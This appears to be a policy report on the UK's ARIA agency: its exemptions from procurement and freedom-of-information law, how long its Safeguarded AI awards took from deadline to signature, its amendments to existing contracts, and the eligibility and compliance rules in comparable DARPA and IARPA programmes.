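The minister can give ARIA binding directions, but only for national security. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* give the example of ordering ARIA to end a partnership. Such an order could stop an AI assurance project with a foreign laboratory if the project tested whether a model could help attack power stations. ARIA must also give the minister any information the minister requests in connection with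 the minister's role, even if ARIA promised a company to keep it confidential. The exceptions are for data protection and legal privilege.

The Act lets the minister attach conditions to ARIA's funding and doesn't specify what those conditions may cover. A government that wanted more influence over ARIA's programmes might try to use them to get it.

Ministers can't dissolve ARIA by regulation until at least February 2032, and even then both Houses of Parliament would have to approve. This makes it easier for ARIA to promise a project several years of support, although Parliament could still dissolve ARIA sooner through a new Act, or ministers could cut its budget.

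### How the procurement exemption stands now

The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* originally created ARIA's procurement exemption by amending the Public Contracts Regulations 2015. Those regulations applied to "contracting authorities," and the amendment excluded ARIA from the definition of that term. A separate amendment did the same for Scotland, which has its own regulations.

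The Procurement Act 2023 came into force on February 24, 2025 and revoked the 2015 regulations, as Ward Hadaway's *Procurement in a Nutshell* explains. The ARIA Act no longer contains its amendment to those regulations, though it still contains its amendment to the Scottish ones. Someone reading only the ARIA Act could easily conclude that the agency had lost its exemption in the rest of the UK.

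ARIA's exemption from procurement law is now in section 2 of the *Procurement Act 2023*, which lists ARIA as an "excluded authority" alongside the intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The exclusion also covers bodies that are under public control only because ARIA controls them, so a company that ARIA set up to run a testing laboratory could be exempt too. Regulations amended the Act on the day it came into force but left ARIA's exclusion in place.

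ARIA's procurement exemption doesn't cover the organizations it funds. A public laboratory that wins an ARIA grant may itself be a contracting authority. If so, it must follow the normal procurement rules when it spends the money on a large computing contract. Procurement law can therefore still delay a project after ARIA signs the grant agreement.

### What an ordinary public buyer must do

According to UK government guidance, ordinary authorities must award public contracts through the procedures in the Procurement Act. They can hold a competition, make a direct award to one supplier, or buy through a framework, which is an existing agreement with suppliers who competed for a place on it. A direct award needs one of the justifications listed in the Act.

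These rules apply to contracts above certain values. For goods and services bought by central government, the threshold has been about £135,000 since January 1, 2026, according to Trowers & Hamlins (2025).

An ordinary agency that wants to spend £1 million on software for testing AI agents publishes a tender notice and normally gives suppliers at least 25 days to bid, if they can bid electronically and have all the documents from the start. To shortlist suppliers first, it must allow another 25 days for them to apply.

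After scoring the bids, the agency sends each bidder an explanation of its result and publishes an award notice. It then waits eight working days before signing, a "standstill" meant to give losing bidders time to sue. If a bidder sues and notifies the agency during the standstill, the agency can't sign until the case ends or a court lets it proceed.

| Step | Ordinary buyer | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
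| Applications for a shortlist, if used | At least 25 days | No legal minimum |
| Bidding | Normally at least 25 days | No legal minimum |
| Standstill | 8 working days, or about 10 to 12 calendar days | None |
| Lawsuit during the standstill | Automatically blocks signature | No automatic block |
| Notice with the contract's details | Within 30 days after signature | None required |

The legal minimum is therefore about 35 days without a shortlist and 60 with one. In an emergency, or after suitable advance notice, the agency can cut the bidding period to 10 days. The law sets no fixed time for writing the tender documents or scoring the bids, and either could easily take longer than the standstill.

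The procurement rules hinder research less than the table suggests. A genuine grant isn't a public contract, so UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, can also award grants without a tender or a standstill. The Procurement Act exempts many contracts for research services meant to benefit the public, and it allows direct awards for prototypes and other experimental work. A university group with a grant to work on verifying neural networks would probably gain nothing from ARIA's exemption, but a startup with a contract to build a finished testing platform would be more likely to benefit.

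### How ARIA uses the freedom

The UK government argued in 2021 that the procurement exemption would let programme managers get new scientific equipment quickly. It also wanted ARIA to make small grants without long competitions. American officials had described managers who met a promising researcher at a conference and made a provisional funding offer before the event ended.

ARIA sometimes awards large sums without a competition. On March 12, 2026, it recorded direct awards of contracts worth about £2.0 million to Callosum and about £3.5 million to AI Sequrity (ARIA, 2026). Both were for research in its Scaling Compute programme, which aims to make AI hardware much more efficient. An ordinary public buyer would have needed to show that the contracts were exempt or that the law allowed a direct award.

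Despite its procurement exemption, ARIA also holds competitions and uses ordinary government buying routes. It hired a recruitment firm for £180,000 through a framework run by the Crown Commercial Service, a government purchasing agency. In 2025 it advertised for an IT services provider on Find a Tender, the official site for public contracts. The notice lists ARIA under "Contracting authority," although ARIA does not legally have that status.

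ARIA has good reasons to advertise contracts voluntarily, since it may not know the best IT supplier and competing bids help it judge the price. Even then, it has more freedom than an ordinary public buyer because it can shorten the bidding period, negotiate with one supplier or abandon the competition without following the Act's procedures.

ARIA's buying plans suggest that legal freedom doesn't always make a purchase fast. ARIA (2026) lists these planned contracts, each with two dates that appear to be the start of the buying process and the start of the contract:

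| Planned contract | Route | Value | Dates |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Partners for one part of a brain-technology programme | Competition | £8.3 million | September to December 2026 |
| Help installing a contacts database | Market assessment | £300,000 | May to October 2026 |
| Transcription software | Direct award | £35,000 | April to August 2026 |

If that reading is right, ARIA allowed more time to buy transcription software without a competition than to choose partners competitively for an £8.3 million research contract. The software may not have been urgent, but the example shows that internal priorities and staff time can matter more than the legal minimum.

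### How much time the procurement exemption saves

The saving depends on what ARIA would have had to do without the exemption:

| ARIA's award | What the law would otherwise require | Time saved |
|---|---|---:|
| Grant, with or without a competition | No tender or standstill | None |
| Contract after an open call of at least 25 days | Standstill | About 10 to 12 days |
| Direct contract that the law would allow | Notices, a written justification and usually a standstill | About 10 to 12 days, plus paperwork |
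| Direct contract that the law would not allow | Full competition | At least 35 days, plus scoring |

Most ARIA programme funding follows an open call, so the first two rows are the usual cases. The invented program from the start of this report took 175 days from the proposal deadline to signature, and saving 12 days would shorten that by about 7%. A slow negotiation over intellectual property could easily cancel out that saving. The next section covers ARIA's actual award times.

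The exemption may matter more for preventing occasional long delays than for reducing the average delay. If one contract in 50 led to a lawsuit that blocked signature for six months, the average delay would be less than four days per contract. But the affected programme would lose half a year, and officials on the other 49 contracts might spend extra time documenting their decisions in case they were sued too.

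The procurement exemption also helps ARIA change direction. An ordinary authority that wants to change a contract substantially may have to hold a new competition, because other companies might have bid for the revised work. ARIA can agree the change with its existing supplier. This matters in AI because a testing method may be out of date before a two-year contract ends. ARIA has already revised its own AI safety programme.

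Opposition MPs worried in 2021 that the procurement exemption would make it easier to give contracts to well-connected people. They had reason to, since the government had recently awarded many pandemic contracts without competition. A rejected supplier also has fewer ways to challenge ARIA. It can seek judicial review, in which a court considers whether a public body acted lawfully, but bringing a case doesn't automatically stop ARIA from signing with someone else.

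ARIA's record so far gives some reassurance. It reported no confirmed fraud, bribery or corruption in the year to March 2026, and its external auditor gave a clean opinion on the accounts. Its internal auditors issued four reports that year, on applicant diversity in recruitment, data governance, programme monitoring and partnerships. None specifically covered how ARIA chooses suppliers, where favoritism would be most likely to appear.

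The case for the procurement exemption is strong for small, experimental contracts, because a full competition could cost more than a poor choice. It is weaker for direct awards of several million pounds. ARIA could address much of the concern about these larger awards by publishing a short explanation of each one when it signs, which would take almost no time.

### What still binds ARIA

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which sponsors ARIA, sets out many of the agency's obligations in its *ARIA Framework Agreement*. The agreement creates no legal powers, but ARIA and DSIT agreed to follow it and the Treasury approved it.

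A public body often needs approval for a business case, a document setting out the costs and benefits of a large project, before it can spend money on the project. Under the agreement, ARIA needed only one business case for the whole funding settlement announced in 2020, instead of a separate approval for each programme. This may save more time than the procurement exemption, because a programme director can move from an idea to a call for proposals without waiting for the Treasury.

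ARIA must still get approval for spending that exceeds its delegated limits or is "novel, contentious or repercussive," a Treasury phrase for unusual spending that could cause controversy or set an expensive precedent. Under the agreement, novel research doesn't count as novel spending. ARIA can therefore fund an unconventional theory of AI safety without special permission, but might need it for an unusual financial arrangement with the researcher.

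Subsidy law also applies. When public money gives a company an advantage over its competitors, the funder may have to check that the subsidy serves a public purpose and is no larger than necessary. The law has a simpler route for companies that receive no more than £315,000 in such support over three financial years. A startup with a £200,000 grant might use that route, while one with a £2 million grant would probably need a full assessment. Ordinary university research usually raises no subsidy problem because universities don't do it as a business.

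The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, audits ARIA's accounts every year and can investigate whether the agency gets value for money. ARIA's grants and contracts must let the auditors see relevant documents held by recipients and their subcontractors. A small AI company should therefore keep good records even if it avoids American cost-accounting rules.

ARIA must also check its partners for security risks, including the transfer of sensitive technology to a hostile state. It is subject to equality and data-protection law, and the Parliamentary Ombudsman can investigate complaints about its conduct.

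Some of these obligations create paperwork for applicants. ARIA's (2024) standard agreement for a grant to an individual is 35 pages long, with schedules on the research, its commercial use and personal data. Because the text is standard, most applicants probably have little to negotiate, but a researcher working alone may want a lawyer to read it.

The framework agreement was due for review by January 2026, but ARIA's July 2026 annual report still refers to the February 2023 version. Officials could tighten the rules on business cases by revising the agreement, whereas Parliament would have to change the law to end the procurement exemption.

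### The freedom-of-information position

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives the public a right to request recorded information from the authorities it covers, which generally have 20 working days to reply. ARIA is exempt because Parliament never added it to the bodies covered; the ARIA Act contains no clause exempting it. Parliament did add ARIA to several other laws that borrow the 2000 Act's definition of a public authority, so ARIA counts as one for data protection and some tax rules.

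ARIA is still subject to the Environmental Information Regulations 2004, which give a similar right to information about the environment, including policies and activities that affect it. Under these regulations, ARIA also normally has 20 working days to reply, or 40 if the request is large and complex. ARIA's research on ways to cool the climate, which includes small outdoor experiments, is an obvious subject for these requests.

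The boundary is less clear for AI. The electricity use of an ARIA-funded computing laboratory could well be environmental information, but ARIA's reasons for rejecting a proposal to verify a language model almost certainly are not. A person's right to information about a laboratory could therefore depend on whether they asked about its power supply or its test results.

People can also request information about ARIA from other organizations covered by the 2000 Act. DSIT is covered and may release what it holds, but under the framework agreement, ARIA isn't expected to send the department more information just to answer a request. Universities are generally covered too, so a journalist could ask one for its ARIA grant application, although the university might withhold parts of it. There is no such right to request information from private companies or nonprofits, which makes ARIA's work with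 them harder to examine.

ARIA's records are also public records under the Public Records Act 1958, so some of them should eventually reach the National Archives. The delay makes them more useful to historians than to teams that want to know why they recently lost a competition.

### What ARIA publishes anyway

The framework agreement requires ARIA to name everyone who receives programme funding, except where national security prevents it. ARIA must also publish the regional distribution of that funding and details of its operating costs above a threshold set by its board. It updates its list of planned purchases every three months and discloses signed contracts and grants worth more than £25,000.

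These lists usually give the recipient, purpose, value and date of each award and how ARIA chose the recipient, so an outsider can find the two direct awards of March 2026. ARIA withholds some individuals' names. For example, it lists members of a climate programme's oversight committee only as "Individual," with each contract valued at £34,500.

The lists show that ARIA made a direct award, but not why it skipped a competition or which other companies it considered. They also leave out reviewers' comments and unsuccessful proposals, so someone who suspected that ARIA favored one approach to AI assurance could count the winners but not compare them with the rejected proposals. If ARIA were subject to freedom-of-information law, it might still withhold some of these documents, but it would have to give a legal reason.

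### How much time the information exemption saves

The government argued for exempting ARIA from freedom-of-information law because it expected the agency to be small, with little capacity for the administrative work of processing requests. It promised that ARIA would publish information about its activities on its own initiative.

The Campaign for Freedom of Information, a British nonprofit, objected to ARIA's freedom-of-information exemption, and Labour and Scottish National Party MPs tried unsuccessfully to remove it from the bill. They pointed out that DARPA, the model for ARIA, is subject to the US Freedom of Information Act. DARPA's example is strong evidence that a fast, risk-taking research agency can operate under such a law.

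ARIA's exemption from freedom-of-information law can speed up awards only by saving the staff time that requests would take up. Answering requests isn't a stage in making an award, so the exemption saves no time directly.

If ARIA received 200 freedom-of-information requests a year and spent eight hours on each, the work would take 1,600 hours, or roughly one full-time job in an agency that had 86 staff in March 2026. This might delay some awards if programme directors and contract lawyers did all the work. Hiring an information officer would keep the delay small, although specialists would still have to help find documents and decide what was sensitive.

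Freedom-of-information law also limits the burden, because a body like ARIA could normally refuse a request if finding the information would take more than about 18 hours. ARIA already has to answer requests for environmental information, so it needs staff who can search its records and apply legal exceptions. Extending the right to its other records would increase their workload, but ARIA wouldn't have to build the system from scratch.

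A better argument for the exemption is that companies might hesitate to share unpatented ideas with an agency that could be required to release them. A startup with a new way to detect deception in AI models would have reason to worry. But the 2000 Act already has exemptions for trade secrets, confidential information and some unfinished research. Parliament could also protect ARIA applicants' proposals, as US law does for OTs, without exempting the agency's own decisions.

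## From call to signature in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is a £59 million ARIA programme that aims for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. Under the original plan, the engineers who run a system such as a power grid would write a mathematical model of it and define precisely what counts as safe. A powerful AI, kept isolated, would design a controller for the grid and write a proof that the controller meets that definition. A much simpler program would check the proof, so nobody would have to trust the AI.

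ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals, divided the programme into three Technical Areas. TA1 builds the tools and has four parts: the theory (TA1.1), the software that implements it (TA1.2), the interface for human experts (TA1.3), and the social and political question of who decides which risks are acceptable (TA1.4). TA2 was meant to train the AI, and TA3 was meant to try the method in fields such as energy and clinical trials.

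ARIA opened these areas to applicants at different times between 2024 and 2026, and canceled two competitions. The programme therefore provides several measurements of how fast one agency makes awards, and some evidence of how cancellations affect applicants.

### Proposals, selection and terms

Most of the calls required little writing. For TA1.1, ARIA used a single stage with no preliminary paper. It limited applications to four pages for the first phase of TA2 and five pages for the 2026 cybersecurity call, in which applicants could request up to £3.5 million. The exception was the second phase of TA2, which allowed 50 pages.

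ARIA judged the four-page TA2 proposals on technical ability, the applicant's capacity to build a well-governed organization, motivation, and benefit to the UK. It expected a good proposal to be outstanding on some criteria and weaker on others. The programme director had to justify the recommendations internally, and ARIA made the final selection by considering the projects as a set, including how varied the applicants were.

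A director with this much discretion can fund three competing mathematical approaches instead of the three highest-scoring proposals, which may all use the same one. This is useful in a field where nobody knows which approach will work. But a strong proposal can be rejected because the director already has a similar one, which the applicant had no way of knowing.

An applicant who thinks the selection was unfair can complain to ARIA, which promises in its *Reporting and policies* to reply within 10 working days. In the public notice for TA1.1, ARIA entered "Not Applicable" where a buyer would normally name the body that reviews complaints.

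After selection, the director and the recipient agree on the activities, milestones and budget. For the second phase of TA2, applicants were to propose their own technical milestones and settle the final version with ARIA at the start of the project. Recipients then report on progress and costs every quarter. Some milestones depend on other teams' work. In the 2025 plan, the TA1.1 theorists were due to hand over a full specification of their mathematical language in September 2026, and the software teams had until August or September 2027 to implement it. A late agreement in one area could therefore delay work in another.

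ARIA followed its usual policy in choosing between grants and contracts. Topos, a mathematics research institute with British and American branches, received grants for theory in 2024 and contracts for further work in 2025. In TA3, ARIA gave grants to universities and contracts to companies.

The terms on intellectual property also varied. ARIA wants the TA1 tools to be open source. For the second phase of TA2, it set no terms and asked applicants to propose their own, because the work might produce AI capabilities too dangerous to publish. It also reserved the right to share applicants' general ideas about governance with their competitors. That could have improved everyone's proposals, but it gave a team with an original idea a reason to describe it vaguely.

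### Award times in ARIA's records

ARIA's quarterly lists of signed agreements give the programme but not the Technical Area, so matching an agreement to a call requires comparing dates, lengths and recipients.

TA1.1 is the easiest call to trace. It opened on April 11, 2024 and closed on May 28, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's funding notice, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA's list for July to September 2024 has 22 Safeguarded AI grants, but one Oxford grant appears twice with the same date and value. Counting that grant once leaves 21, all but one of which last 12 months. ARIA signed the first on August 13, 77 days after the deadline, and the last on September 27, 122 days after it.

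ARIA's next quarterly list adds a 12-month grant to University College London, signed on November 19. If that grant also came from TA1.1, the slowest agreement took 175 days and the median was about 108. The 22 agreements were worth about £5.5 million in total. ARIA had expected 10 to 16 awards and up to £3.5 million in the first year, so it seems to have funded more work than planned, although some projects may have needed two agreements.

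The TA3 call closed on October 2, 2024, and ARIA planned to start the projects in November or December. Only HASH, a software startup, appears to have had an agreement by the end of December. It signed on December 17, 76 days after the call closed. ARIA signed eight more agreements that fit the call between January 16 and February 26, 2025, and the median time from the call's close to signature was 123 days for all nine. One version of the list of agreements for that quarter stops at March 3 and is followed by blank pages, so some agreements may be missing and the true median may be higher.

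The remaining calls give less complete figures:

| Call | Proposal deadline | Signatures | Likely matches | Days from deadline to signature |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| TA1.1 | May 28, 2024 | August 13 to November 19, 2024 | 22 | 77 to 175 (median 108) |
| TA3 | October 2, 2024 | December 17, 2024 to February 26, 2025 | 9 | 76 to 147 (median 123) |
| Probably TA1.4 | January 2, 2025 | From April 7, 2025 | 1 | 95 |
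| TA1.2 and TA1.3 | By April 2, 2025 | July 14 to September 4, 2025 | 5 | At least 103 for the first and 155 for the last |
| TA2, first phase | April 30, 2025 | July 10 and 18, 2025 | 2 | 71 and 79 |

ARIA's call with the January 2025 deadline was probably for TA1.4, because the first new agreement that fits is the one ARIA signed with the AI & Democracy Foundation on April 7. The forecasting company Metaculus signed on June 19. If that agreement came from the same call, it took 168 days from deadline to signature.

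For TA1.2 and TA1.3, the matching agreements are five software contracts, each worth more than £1 million and lasting at least 27 months, long enough to reach the 2027 delivery date. On April 2, 2025, ARIA wrote that it was still selecting and negotiating with recipients in both areas. The application deadline must already have passed, so counting from that day gives a minimum time to signature. The contracts were not necessarily behind schedule, because in late 2024 ARIA had forecast a July 2025 start for TA1.2.

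HASH, one of these recipients, got some money early. In June 2025 ARIA signed a one-month letter of intent with it for £44,099, 42 days before the full contract for about £3 million. A letter like this could let a startup begin work while lawyers finish the contract, without risking its own money on a project that might fall through.

The first phase of TA2 was the quickest, and it is the only call here with a published timetable for every stage:

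| Stage | Planned | Days after deadline |
|---|---|---:|
| Proposals due | April 30, 2025 | 0 |
| Review | May 19 | 19 |
| Applicants told the result | May 30 | 30 |
| Agreements signed | By June 27 | 58 |

The two matching agreements, for about £100,000 each, came 13 and 21 days after the last planned date, according to ARIA's list for that quarter. If ARIA told applicants the result on time, the negotiations took 41 and 49 days instead of the 28 it had allowed. The delay was modest, but each project was meant to last only three and a half months and had to produce a proposal by October 1.

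Signing times also varied within a single call. All the TA1.1 applicants had the same deadline and all received grants, yet some waited more than six weeks longer than others. The size of the grant doesn't explain the difference, since the University of Birmingham signed for £596,349 after 97 days and the University of Pisa took 121 days to sign for £64,560. The first two agreements went to individuals, who have no university contracts office to consult. ARIA's capacity may have mattered too, since it had 49 staff at the end of September 2024 and had signed 42 research agreements in the previous three months.

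DARPA planned for 155 days between the proposal deadline and the start of work for AIQ, and 66 days for CLARA. ARIA's medians, which are based on agreements it signed, fall between these two planned figures.

Payment adds several more weeks. The Glasgow Lab for AI Verification, a small company, signed its TA1.1 grant on August 28, 2024. ARIA's first listed payment to it was £25,722 on November 29, 93 days after signature and 185 days after the proposal deadline. ARIA's payment lists leave out sums below £25,000, so the company may have received a smaller payment earlier. ARIA also became slightly slower to pay invoices, paying 89% within 30 days in the spring of 2024 and 79% in the first three months of 2025.

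### The £18 million competition that ARIA stopped

The second phase of TA2 was the largest award in the programme, at 31% of its budget. ARIA wanted one new nonprofit, based in the UK, to do all the machine-learning work. Its call for this phase, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), opened on June 25, 2025 and was due to close on October 1.

Applicants had to answer five technical questions and nine about the organization, including its legal form, the powers of its board, its security and its long-term income. They also needed evidence that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if ARIA made the award. ARIA suggested including letters from people willing to join the organization if it won.

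The first phase was meant to pay for some of this work. It offered up to five teams enough money for one or two people to spend three and a half months on a full proposal, but the second phase was open to everyone, including teams without this funding. ARIA warned in April that it might fund none of them.

According to programme director David Dalrymple's account in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that ordinary commercial progress would soon supply many of the abilities TA2 was supposed to develop, so a dedicated team was worth much less. Shortly before applications closed, he told two colleagues that he would more likely than not select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and the chief executive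 approved the decision on a call.

An ordinary funder might have needed weeks of committee meetings to do the same. ARIA kept £18 million for work it considered more useful, and the applicants avoided a review and interviews that would probably not have led to an award. The money could go to a broader version of the TA1 tools, which Dalrymple hoped AI companies would use to train models to write provably correct software.

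The applicants still lost a lot of time and money. By the planned closing date, the call would have been open for 98 days. Judging by the first-phase grants, a serious proposal cost about £100,000, so five teams without grants might have spent half a million pounds between them. That excludes the time of outside funders who considered contributing and researchers who considered changing jobs. ARIA doesn't appear to have published how many teams were preparing proposals or whether it compensated any of them.

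ARIA did warn that it might fund nobody, which answers part of this complaint, but a team that accepts the risk of losing still normally expects someone to read its proposal. ARIA could also have acted sooner, because part of the trend Dalrymple cited across the last four or five leading models should have been visible when the call opened in June. Reviewing the programme's assumptions then might have avoided most of the wasted work. For future calls of this size, a small payment to applicants if the agency withdraws would cost little compared with the award and would give the agency a reason to check its assumptions before opening.

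### From energy grids to cybersecurity

Next, in early 2026, ARIA canceled its planned second TA3 call, which was for physical applications such as energy networks and supply chains. According to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, TA3 had rested partly on the possibility that developers would not make the most dangerous AI openly available, and events had disproved it. Existing TA3 projects could continue to their planned end dates, and ARIA would consider extending a few that had made exceptional progress. This cancellation probably harmed applicants less than the TA2 one, since the call had not opened.

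The revised programme thesis of May 2026 has only two Technical Areas, tools and applications, and the applications are in cybersecurity. ARIA argues that AI has made software attacks cheaper and could do the same for the best defense, a mathematical proof that a program has no exploitable faults. Such proofs used to be extremely slow to write. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA's call for proposals, gives the example of seL4, an operating system core whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify.

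The call offers £20 million. ARIA planned to fund three to six "blue teams" at £2.5 million to £3.5 million each to build and verify software, and one "red team" at £2 million to £3 million to attack it. The blue teams work under ARIA's research terms and the red team under its terms for commercial services. The planned schedule was much faster than the programme's earlier record:

| Step | Planned date | Days after call | Days after deadline |
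|---|---|---:|---:|
| Call published | May 20, 2026 | 0 | – |
| First deadline | July 1 | 42 | 0 |
| Successful teams told | July 31 | 72 | 30 |
| Work starts | September 1 | 104 | 62 |

None of the matching agreements from the programme's earlier calls was signed within 62 days of the deadline. A delay here would reduce the time for research, because every project has to end by November 30, 2027. Teams work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify something, one for the red team to attack it and one to choose the next target. A team that started on September 1, 2026 would have time for eight full cycles.

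ARIA has not yet named the winners. On its current funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, it promises an announcement "in the coming months." The latest list of signed agreements it appears to have published ends on June 30, 2026, the day before the deadline, so the list doesn't show whether the teams have contracts. They may have signed and started work without public notice.

Since then, blue teams have been able to apply at any time, and ARIA reviews proposals in quarterly batches. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a cut-off of October 31, 2026 and a decision date of November 30 for the second batch. If a team selected that day signed within ARIA's usual six-week target, it would start on January 11, 2027 and have time for five full cycles before the end date.

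Under this system, a team that misses a deadline no longer has to wait for ARIA to design another call, but its wait depends on when it submits its proposal. Suppose each review takes 30 days and each agreement takes 42 more. A proposal sent just before a cut-off would reach agreement in 72 days, and one sent just after it would take about 163. If proposals arrived evenly through the quarter, the average would be about 118 days, close to the medians for TA1.1 and TA3. Applicants who know the cut-off can avoid most of the extra wait, but ARIA may change the dates, pause the call or fund nobody in a given quarter.

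ARIA intends to continue with this format. In mid-2026, it forecast a £10 million rolling call shared between Safeguarded AI and Scaling Trust, the programme with the prize Arena. It expected the first agreements to start in December.

### Adding money to existing agreements

While ARIA was preparing the cybersecurity call, it put much more money into the programme's existing teams. It did so by amending their agreements, which needs no call, no competing proposals and no second round of outside review. ARIA's lists include any amendment that adds more than half of an agreement's original value, and six recipients from this field appear in the first half of 2026:

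| Recipient | Original agreement | Original value | Latest amendment | Value after amendments |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| HASH | TA3 contract, December 2024 | £0.82 million | April 12 | £6.51 million |
| Ink & Switch | Software contract, July 2025 | £3.20 million | April 21 | £4.92 million |
| University of Birmingham | TA3 grant, February 2025 | £0.62 million | May 4 | £1.51 million |
| Topos (UK) | TA1.1 grant, September 2024 | £0.48 million | May 12 | £1.93 million |
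| Topos (US) | TA1.1 grant, September 2024 | £0.30 million | May 19 | £0.99 million |
| Galois | Seed contract, July 2025 | £0.18 million | June 8 | £3.38 million |

Galois, an American company that specializes in software verification, entered through a separate competition for small "seed" projects in the same research field.

Between April and June 2026, these amendments added about £12.7 million, more than the roughly £10.4 million in all the agreements that match TA1.1 and TA3. ARIA's list shows no new Safeguarded AI agreements in those three months. Anyone who followed only the calls for proposals would have missed most of the programme's activity.

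The lists don't say when each negotiation began, so we can't calculate the time to award in the usual way. A rough substitute is the time since ARIA changed its plan, which it announced on November 28, 2025, when it said it would expand the TA1 tools. On January 5, 2026, 38 days later, ARIA added £597,300 to the grant held by Topos's British branch for new, related work. HASH's amendment came 135 days after the announcement, and the teams that won the cybersecurity competition were due to start 277 days after the announcement. ARIA may have begun talking to Topos before November 28, but the amendment was still much faster than a new call.

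An amendment is faster than a new award because it skips the announcement, the weeks of proposal writing and the review of competing bids. The two sides have already agreed on most of the legal terms, and ARIA has already checked the organization's identity and finances, so they mainly have to settle the new work, its milestones and its price. The researchers are also in place, whereas a new team might spend its first months hiring.

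ARIA has also seen these teams' work, which tells it more about their ability than a five-page proposal could. By April 2026 it had worked with the startup HASH for more than a year, and its TA3 team had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate.

The weakness is that the original competition was for much smaller contracts. HASH competed for a contract of £818,134, about 13% of what its agreement is now worth. Galois's original contract was about 5% of its current value. Other organizations might have applied, or put more effort into applying, if they had known the award could grow to several million pounds. ARIA could agree these changes without a new competition because it is exempt from procurement law.

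HASH's case is also concerning because ARIA had planned a second competition for TA3 and then canceled it. HASH and Birmingham both received larger TA3 agreements afterward, probably as the extensions ARIA had mentioned for exceptional teams. ARIA presumably compared the TA3 teams with one another before choosing, so there was some competition. But it published no criteria, and organizations outside the first phase could not take part. The list describes HASH's extra £5.7 million only as an extension of scope and duration with an increase in value, so it is unclear whether the company is continuing its supply-chain work or doing something else.

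The size of an amendment and its similarity to the original work seem the best guides to when this route is justified. Topos's first amendment was for related work and roughly doubled a grant it had won in open competition. A new call for £597,300 would have taken months, and the same people might well have won. An amendment that multiplies a contract by eight is closer to a new award, and ARIA could have asked a few outside experts to review HASH's without losing much time. If the review had taken the 30 days ARIA allows for a batch of cybersecurity proposals, HASH would have signed by mid-May, well before the first cybersecurity team was due to start.

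In its cybersecurity call, ARIA deals with part of the problem in advance by telling all potential applicants that a team close to real-world use may receive additional money during the project. The call gives no maximum for these additions. ARIA's lists would also omit some of them, because a team with a £3 million agreement could receive another £1.5 million without crossing the threshold for publication.

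## Who is eligible, and what compliance costs

A team with no existing agreement to amend must first be eligible for an award and then be able to accept it, and the second is often harder. A five-person nonprofit is formally eligible for most of DARPA's calls on AI, but some of them require staff with security clearances, an accounting system that satisfies government auditors, or computer security that can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

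### Foreign organizations and researchers

DARPA sets its nationality rules program by program. For AIQ, its program on predicting how AI models will perform, DARPA accepted proposals from foreign organizations and individuals if they complied with applicable security rules and export controls. For SABER, which attacks the AI in military vehicles and drones, DARPA excluded them completely, even as subcontractors.

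SABER's other conditions ruled out most American newcomers. The lead organization had to be able to store and process material classified as secret. It needed at least three managers who were US citizens and already had final secret clearances, which would be most of the staff at a five-person nonprofit. It also had to show that, within 90 days of the award, its team could have enough cleared sites and an approved computer system for secret work. To get a facility clearance, an organization needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it.

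IARPA's calls usually allow foreign participants under conditions like AIQ's. IARPA doesn't always sign its own awards, however. The U.S. Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* (2019) solicited work for an IARPA program on detecting hidden malicious behavior in AI models. An Army contracting office issued it, so performers had to follow the Defense Department's rules as well as IARPA's.

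### Government laboratories and research centers

Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, are research organizations that the government funds and outside bodies run. They have extensive experience testing military systems, but DARPA normally keeps them out of its competitions. According to DARPA's general terms, an FFRDC can join a proposal, even as a subcontractor, only if it shows that the private sector can't do the work. It also needs a letter from its government sponsor citing the center's legal authority to compete with industry. Government laboratories must meet similar conditions.

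Federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) usually work on the government's side. For its SABER program, DARPA said the team running the exercises might include FFRDCs, national laboratories and university-affiliated research centers, which have a similar long-term relationship with the government. DARPA would fund one of these centers as an ordinary performer only as an exception.

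IARPA's calls normally exclude the centers, even as subcontractors. In an early policy on conflicts of interest, IARPA explained that the centers, as trusted agents of the government, see sensitive government information and other companies' proprietary data. A startup has reason to welcome the exclusion, since it might otherwise have to show an unpatented testing method to a laboratory that could bid against it the following year.

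### Keeping advisers and testers apart from builders

AI assurance is a small field, so the people best placed to advise DARPA on a funding call may also be among the most likely to apply. Under a DARPA staff instruction (DARPA, 2022), an organization that supports a DARPA office, for example with technical advice or administration, can't also do DARPA research unless the deputy director approves in writing. This applies to all DARPA programs, including those the organization has never advised on. Applicants must also disclose any support work that ended within the previous year.

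Independent testers face fewer restrictions. If a firm's sole role is to verify and validate a particular system, DARPA ordinarily bars it only from the programs it is testing. A nonprofit that checked AIQ's results for the government could therefore still compete for CLARA, DARPA's program on verifiable AI, unless it had helped write the CLARA call.

An applicant with a conflict of interest must propose a plan to manage it. The contracting officer, the head of contracting and the deputy director must all approve the plan before DARPA grants a waiver. They consider it only after DARPA has selected the proposal, so the extra work falls in the negotiation period, which is already the slowest part of many awards. DARPA can reject a proposal if the applicant hides a conflict.

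Individual programs add their own limits. In SABER, a lead organization could apply to build attack tools or to integrate them into one toolkit, but not both. This presumably kept integrators from favoring their own tools. A subcontractor could join only one team, so a startup with an unusually good attack method had to choose a team without knowing which would win.

### Registration, accounting and disclosure

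Every US performer starts by registering in the System for Award Management (SAM), the federal register of organizations that do business with the government. According to DARPA's SABER call, a new registration took 7 to 10 business days on average to process. Registration is free, but DARPA would not consider a SABER proposal from an unregistered organization, so a team that started late could miss the competition. Performers also need an account in the Defense Department's electronic invoicing system before DARPA can make an award.

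The accounting review applies to procurement contracts that reimburse costs, but not to OTs. DARPA requires a company without an approved accounting system to complete a standard form, SF 1408, on how its system works, including whether it records hours by project and separates project costs from general overhead. DARPA suggests sending the form with the proposal to save time.

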